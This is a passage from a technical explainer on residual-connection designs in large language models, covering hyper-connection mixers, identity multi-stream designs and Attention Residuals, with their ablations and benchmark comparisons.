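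The trained 27-billion-parameter model fits this account. Individual mixers had many entries between 0.05 and 0.5, but the products over 30 or more layers had entries between about 0.17 and 0.35, close to the 0.25 that a plain average over four streams would give. Even weak mixing brings the product close to an average over many layers. If the smallest entry of every 4 × 4 mixer is 0.02, σ is at most 0.92, and at most about 8% of any difference remains after 30 layers.

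Because the procedure stops after 20 rounds, even the mean is slightly inexact. A column sum of 1.6 in the product means one early stream counts 1.6 times as much as it should in the later mean, while others count less.

Training cannot prevent the fading either, as long as the entries stay non-negative. Li and colleagues showed that only permutations keep all the differences between streams at full size, and a permutation swaps whole streams without blending them. Mixers with negative entries can preserve both the mean and the size of the differences, but the new streams are then no longer weighted averages of the old ones. Mixers close to a permutation also need the most rounds of normalisation. By a rough estimate, 20 rounds are accurate enough only for memories of up to about eight layers.

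Several groups have replaced the repeated normalisation with formulas that satisfy the constraint exactly. According to *cmHC* (2026), the mHC-lite design learns a weighted average of all the permutation matrices, of which there are 24 for four streams and 40,320 for eight. Lyubinin's *TBP-mHC* (2026) can produce every doubly stochastic matrix using (n − 1)² parameters for n streams, which is 9 for four streams and 49 for eight. *go-mHC* (2026) also computes the matrix directly. These methods remove the drift in the column sums but not the fading, which the constraint itself causes.

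### How DeepSeek-V4 uses its four streams

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 24 April 2026, according to its model card (DeepSeek, 2026). Both use mHC with four streams and 20 rounds of normalisation. Pro has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters, and Flash has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters.

DeepSeek still had loss spikes when training these models, despite the stable mixing. It traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers and controlled them by limiting those values and changing how the model chose experts. The constraint prevents instability from the product of mixers, but the branches can still cause instability.

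Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the mixers of the trained Flash model in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* The average mixer moved about 9% of each stream's weight to the other streams in layers 0 to 21, close to the 10% in the two-stream example, but only about 2% in layers 22 to 42. If each mixer spread these amounts evenly over the other three streams, a difference between streams would shrink to about 0.3% of its original size over the first half of the layers, but only to about 36% over the second half.

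The streams nevertheless remained distinct. After the first layer, the average cosine similarity between two streams was about 0.40. The branches keep re-creating the differences because they write unevenly across the streams. A typical sublayer mostly read from and wrote to about two of the four streams, and the streams used most changed with depth.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the trained model without retraining it and measured perplexity on web text.

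| Change | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Late mixers (layers 22–42) set to the identity | 1.9% |
| Early mixers (layers 0–21) set to the identity | 41.4% |
| Early mixers fixed at their average over many texts | 0.2% |
| Each sublayer limited to its three largest read or write weights | 2.4–2.7% |
| Each sublayer limited to its two largest read or write weights | 12.1–14.0% |

The late mixers can evidently be replaced by identity shortcuts with little effect on performance. The early ones matter, but their mixing barely needs to depend on the token. Like any lesion test, this shows what the finished model depends on. Its early branches learned to work with mixed streams, so the 41.4% does not measure how well a model trained without mixing would do.

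Smaller models use their streams differently. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of hyper-connection models with 120 and 360 million parameters, in which one stream dominated throughout and the mixers stayed close to the identity. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026), which adds mHC to existing models, also found near-identity mixers but little sign of a dominant stream. Streams with similar contents may also have different roles. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) removed streams, then selectively restored them, and found that some pairs were redundant while others were complementary or unequal in influence.

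### Models that drop the mixer

Two other large models of 2026 kept the parallel streams but dropped the mixing between them. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, with 78 layers and 770 billion parameters, has four streams and what the company calls identity hyper-connections. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 125 billion parameters, not counting its embedding tables for word sequences. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes its four streams and a learned gate that adjusts each entry of what a sublayer reads from them. The team left out the mixer to reduce memory traffic during text generation.

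The full Qwen training run had no loss spikes. In stress tests at four times the best learning rate, the previous architecture spiked often, while the new recipe stayed stable. A separate comparison showed that the read gate was a major reason for this stability, though the new optimiser also contributed. Several streams can therefore be stable without doubly stochastic mixing, since fixing the mixer to the identity removes the product of mixing matrices that can destabilise training.

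Without a mixer, each of the four streams has its own identity shortcut and contains its starting vector plus a differently weighted sum of all the branch outputs so far. A late layer can emphasise some earlier outputs over others by changing how much it reads from each stream, which a single stream does not allow. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) provides some evidence that the benefit comes from this selective reading and writing. Training text-retrieval models with different objectives for different streams improved retrieval, even when the mixers were fixed to the identity.

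Researchers have not settled whether weak mixing is a fault. *cmHC* treats it as a problem to correct. Zhao and colleagues, however, see the Tencent and Qwen designs as consistent with their finding that a model does not need all of mHC's freedom. DeepSeek has kept the mixer. In V4.1-Flash, according to Raschka, each sublayer computes the next sublayer's read weights in advance, so the hardware can update, mix and read the four streams in a single pass.

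## Attention Residuals: learned weights in place of a fixed sum

Parallel streams give a late layer several weighted sums, but each sum still merges the earlier outputs. In March 2026, researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI proposed in *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) to keep the outputs separate and have every layer learn how much weight to give each one. They wanted to stop the dilution of layers in pre-norm models, where every earlier output has a weight of 1. They also objected that attention and feed-forward sublayers receive the same sum, even if different mixtures would suit them better.

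Attention Residuals compares the residual stream to a recurrent network, which compresses all earlier input into one state. Transformers replaced that state with attention over earlier tokens, and the paper's method similarly replaces the fixed sum with attention over earlier layers. Models have far fewer layers than texts have tokens, so the extra arithmetic is modest.

Previous designs had also given layers direct access to the outputs of earlier layers. DenseNet, an image network, concatenated these outputs. DenseFormer, a language model from 2024, learned a weight for each one, and these weights stayed fixed after training. In the Kimi Team's design, the weights also depend on the token.

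### A weighted average of earlier outputs

Let v₀ be a token's embedding and vᵢ the output of sublayer i. Each sublayer has a learned vector w, called its query, which it uses to score every earlier output:

sᵢ = w · vᵢ / rms(vᵢ).

Here rms is the root mean square of the vector's entries, so the score depends on the output's direction and not on its length. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the sublayer's input h is the weighted average:

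αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), h = Σ αᵢvᵢ.

The branch normalises h and computes an output, which joins the list for later sublayers. Suppose the query is (0.5, 1) and there are three earlier outputs, including the embedding.

| Source | Vector | Divided by rms | Score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.67 |
| v₁ | (4, −4) | (1, −1) | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
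| v₂ | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.24 |

The weighted average is about (0.54, 0.79), which is closest in direction to v₀. An ordinary residual stream would contain the sum, (3, −1), which is closest to v₁, the longest vector. Making v₁ ten times as long would leave its weight at 0.09, but v₁ would then dominate the average, because the vectors are normalised only when computing the scores.

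Since the weights are positive and sum to 1, the weighted average can't be longer than the longest source. The sum of 100 vectors of length 1 has a length of 10 if they are all at right angles and 100 if they all point the same way, but their weighted average is never longer than 1. The layer outputs could still grow, but a layer no longer needs a long output to influence later layers, because the later layers' queries can give that output a large weight.

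The queries start at zero, which makes all the weights equal. Each branch's input is then the ordinary sum divided by the number of sources, and the branch's normalisation removes that factor. An untrained model with Attention Residuals therefore computes the same function as an ordinary pre-norm model, and the two diverge only as training changes the queries.

### Grouping layers to save memory

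In the full version, each sublayer needs every earlier output. In small training runs this takes no extra memory, because backpropagation keeps those outputs anyway. Large runs usually discard outputs and recompute them later, and they divide the layers among machines. The full version would therefore have to store the outputs and send them between machines. *Depth Memory* (2026) points out that the full version also needs extra memory when the trained model runs.

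Block Attention Residuals, a version that uses fewer computing resources, divides the sublayers into about eight groups. Outputs within a group add up as usual. Each sublayer then takes a weighted average of the embedding, the totals of the finished groups, and the running total of its own group. With 54 sublayers in groups of six, each average has at most ten sources.

For a text of 128,000 tokens, eight group totals take up 15 GB. Spreading them over several devices reduces this to about 1.9 GB per device, and processing the text in chunks reduces it to under 0.3 GB. In a model with 128 sublayers, the full version would store 16 times as many vectors.

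The grouped version also moves little data. In a typical configuration, it reads and writes the equivalent of 5.5 vectors for each token at each sublayer, compared with 3 for an ordinary shortcut, 24 for the full version and 34 for mHC with four streams. It can do this because the queries are the same for every token, which lets the hardware score the finished groups for several sublayers in one pass. The team measured less than 4% extra training time with the layers divided among machines, and less than 2% extra delay when generating text.

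### Comparisons at five sizes

The Kimi Team trained mixture-of-experts models of five sizes on 39 to 119 billion tokens. They chose the training settings for the ordinary model and reused them for the others, which should favour the ordinary one. The table gives validation losses, with an mHC variant for comparison.

| Active parameters | Ordinary | Grouped | Full | mHC variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
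| 194 million | 1.931 | 1.909 | 1.899 | 1.906 |
| 241 million | 1.895 | 1.875 | 1.874 | 1.869 |
| 296 million | 1.829 | 1.809 | 1.804 | 1.807 |
| 436 million | 1.766 | 1.746 | 1.737 | 1.747 |
| 528 million | 1.719 | 1.693 | 1.692 | 1.694 |

Both versions beat ordinary addition at every model size, and their advantage does not shrink as the models grow. From curves fitted to these results, the team estimated that an ordinary model would need 1.25 times as much computation to match the grouped version. That extra computation corresponds to a loss reduction of only 0.022, because loss falls slowly as computation increases.

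Two of the paper's other conclusions are less secure. It reports that the gap between the grouped and full versions narrows with scale, but the gaps (0.010, 0.001, 0.005, 0.009 and 0.001) do not shrink steadily. It also reports that the full version outperforms mHC, but it does so at only four of the five sizes.

### Where the improvement comes from

The team changed one part of the design at a time in the model with 436 million active parameters and 16 layers (32 sublayers).

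| Design | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 1.766 |
| DenseFormer | 1.767 |
| Only the last eight outputs and the embedding | 1.764 |
| One group of 32 sublayers | 1.757 |
| Learned weights that ignore the token | 1.749 |
| Groups of four sublayers | 1.746 |
| Full version, scores without normalisation | 1.743 |
| Full version | 1.737 |
| Full version, query computed from the token | 1.731 |

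With a single group, the model has an ordinary residual stream, except that each sublayer can weight the embedding separately from everything else. This change alone gives 0.009 of the full version's 0.029 improvement.

Attention Residuals takes DenseFormer's failure to improve on ordinary addition as evidence that the weights need to depend on the input. Token-dependent weights do help, but the paper's own test suggests they are not required for a gain, since token-independent weights kept 0.017 of the improvement, more than half. ANCRe's learned weights, which also sum to 1 and do not depend on the token, likewise improved a language model.

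The model limited to recent outputs and the embedding did about as well as the ordinary one, which includes all earlier outputs with equal weight. Older outputs therefore seem useful mainly when a layer can select among them.

Attention Residuals also changed the best ratio of width to number of layers. The team compared 25 combinations of depth, width and number of attention heads, holding computation and active parameters constant. Attention Residuals lowered the loss in all 25, by 0.019 to 0.063. The best ratio was about 60 for ordinary models and about 45 with Attention Residuals, so the best model was deeper. This supports the view that ordinary addition leaves some depth unused, although deeper models also take longer to run.

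### The 48-billion-parameter model

For the largest test, the Kimi Team trained two models on about 1.4 trillion tokens each. Each model had 48 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token. One used ordinary addition and the other used nine groups of six sublayers. Both models used the architecture of Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear, but Raschka notes in *attention residuals* that the released Kimi Linear model uses ordinary addition.

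| Benchmark | What it tests | Ordinary | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 36.9 | 44.4 |
| Math | Competition mathematics | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| C-Eval | Exams in Chinese | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 69.9 | 71.8 |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 81.7 | 82.4 |
| HellaSwag | Likely continuations | 83.2 | 83.4 |
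| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam knowledge | 52.2 | 52.2 |

Across the 15 benchmarks, the average score rose from 68.9 to 70.8, and the median gain was 1.2 points. The team suggests that reasoning tasks gain most because later layers can retrieve earlier results and build on them. The largest gain, 7.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, is weak evidence for this because the benchmark has only 198 questions, so the gain amounts to about 15 of them. The gains in mathematics and programming are also consistent with this explanation, but they come from a single pair of models.

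The team also measured the size of each layer's output and gradient. In the ordinary model, output size rose steadily with depth. With grouping, it rose within each group and then fell back, so it stayed bounded. Much of this pattern follows from the design, because the running total restarts at every group. Restarting also keeps each sublayer's output larger relative to the total it joins. If all outputs were independent and equally long, the last sublayer in a group of six would add a vector 45% as long as that total, compared with 14% for the 54th sublayer of an ordinary model.

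Gradients in the ordinary model were much larger in the earliest layers than elsewhere, while those in the grouped model were more even across layers. The team attributes the more even spread to the softmax, since giving one source more weight leaves less for the others.

### What becomes of the identity path

The full version has no identity shortcut because each sublayer receives a new average of earlier outputs, which does not include the previous sublayer's input. In the grouped version, identity shortcuts remain within each group, where the running total passes from one sublayer to the next unchanged.

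Equal weights give a pre-norm residual network, and putting all the weight on the latest output gives a plain network. Training starts from equal weights and shifts some of the weight to the latest output. In the 16-layer model, each sublayer gave its immediate predecessor the most weight on average. The embedding also kept a noticeable weight throughout, especially in the inputs to attention sublayers. Feed-forward sublayers relied more on recent outputs, and a few sublayers drew on much older ones.

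Putting a large weight on the previous output is not the same as preserving the input, because in the full version that output contains only what its branch computed. Anything older must come from the other sources.

*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) measured how widely the weights spread in a 24-layer model. Just before the model predicted the next token, they were about as spread out as an equal average of 19 of the 49 available sources. With eight groups, the figure was 3.6 out of 9. The final prediction therefore draws on several depths.

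Su also derived the gradient that a source receives from one sublayer that reads it. If g is the gradient at the average h, then the gradient at vᵢ is

αᵢg + αᵢ⟨g, vᵢ − h⟩∇sᵢ,

where ∇sᵢ is the derivative of the score with respect to vᵢ. The first term is the direct path. An ordinary stream would pass on g with a factor of 1, whereas here the factor is αᵢ. However, the average is shorter than the sum would be, and normalising a shorter vector enlarges the gradient. With equal weights, the two effects cancel exactly.

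The second term arises because changing vᵢ also changes its weight. It contains the difference between the source and the average, much as the gradient of a highway gate contains H − x.

The gradient's direct path from a later sublayer to an earlier output passes through a single weight, however many layers lie between them, so it avoids the long product of carry gates in a highway network. If a later sublayer gives an earlier output a weight of 0.05, that output directly receives 5% of the gradient at the sublayer's input, and the contributions from all later sublayers add up. But softmax weights can be close to zero, unlike the fixed weight of 1 on an identity shortcut. If every later sublayer gave an output a weight near zero, the branch that produced it would receive almost no gradient.

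### Released models and independent tests

According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot used Attention Residuals in Kimi K3, whose weights it released on 27 July 2026. The model has 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but that figure reflects the combined effect of Attention Residuals and changes to the attention layers, the experts and the training data.

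The Russian company Yandex tested the method separately before adopting it. The Alice AI Team (2026), in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, used groups of eight sublayers in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Loss fell by about 0.017, GSM8K accuracy in English rose by 4.9 points, and MMLU-Pro scores rose by about 3 points in both Russian and English. The team also found that loss on held-out training documents poorly predicted how models ranked on benchmarks, so the benchmark gains are more informative than the drop in loss. The released 80-billion-parameter model uses the same grouped design.

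Su, an independent researcher, reproduced the improvement at half a billion parameters. Loss fell from 2.997 with ordinary addition to 2.972 with the full version and 2.964 with 16 groups. The grouped version did better than the full one, unlike in the Kimi Team's tests, so finer access to earlier outputs does not always help.

A simplification produced a further gain of about the same size. Su computed the scores from only 128 of each output's 1,024 entries but still averaged the whole vectors. With eight groups, this lowered the mean loss over three runs from 2.973 to 2.944. Using a quarter of the entries also lowered the loss in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, by 0.019 and 0.032 respectively. Those larger tests did not include a model with ordinary addition, so they are evidence only for the simplification.

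Kimi K3 uses queries with 7,168 entries to weight at most nine sources, and queries this long may not be necessary. Its 186 active queries can span at most 186 independent directions. Su proved that, under certain conditions on the rest of the network, a model's vectors can be rotated so that only that many entries affect the scores, without changing the model's output. Su converted six smaller models this way, raising their loss by less than 0.0001, but did not convert K3.

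Other variants change what a layer weights or how finely it applies the weights. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* splits each vector into parts and gives each part its own weights, without adding parameters. The Kimi Team had tried splitting vectors into 16 parts in the grouped version, but the loss rose from 1.746 to 1.752. They concluded that when a layer's output is useful, it tends to be useful as a whole.

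*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) examines which vectors to use as sources. In an ordinary residual network, a branch's output equals the change from its sublayer's input to the next sublayer's input. With Attention Residuals, the two differ because each sublayer's input is a new weighted average of the sources, so designers must choose which one to use as a source.

Most of this evidence comes from language models. One developer adapted the 50-layer ResNet as *AttnRes-50* and reports that the method did not seem to work for classifying images from 100 ImageNet classes. One informal test is weak evidence, but the method may help less in a network with only 16 residual blocks, because there are fewer earlier outputs to weight and less dilution to correct.
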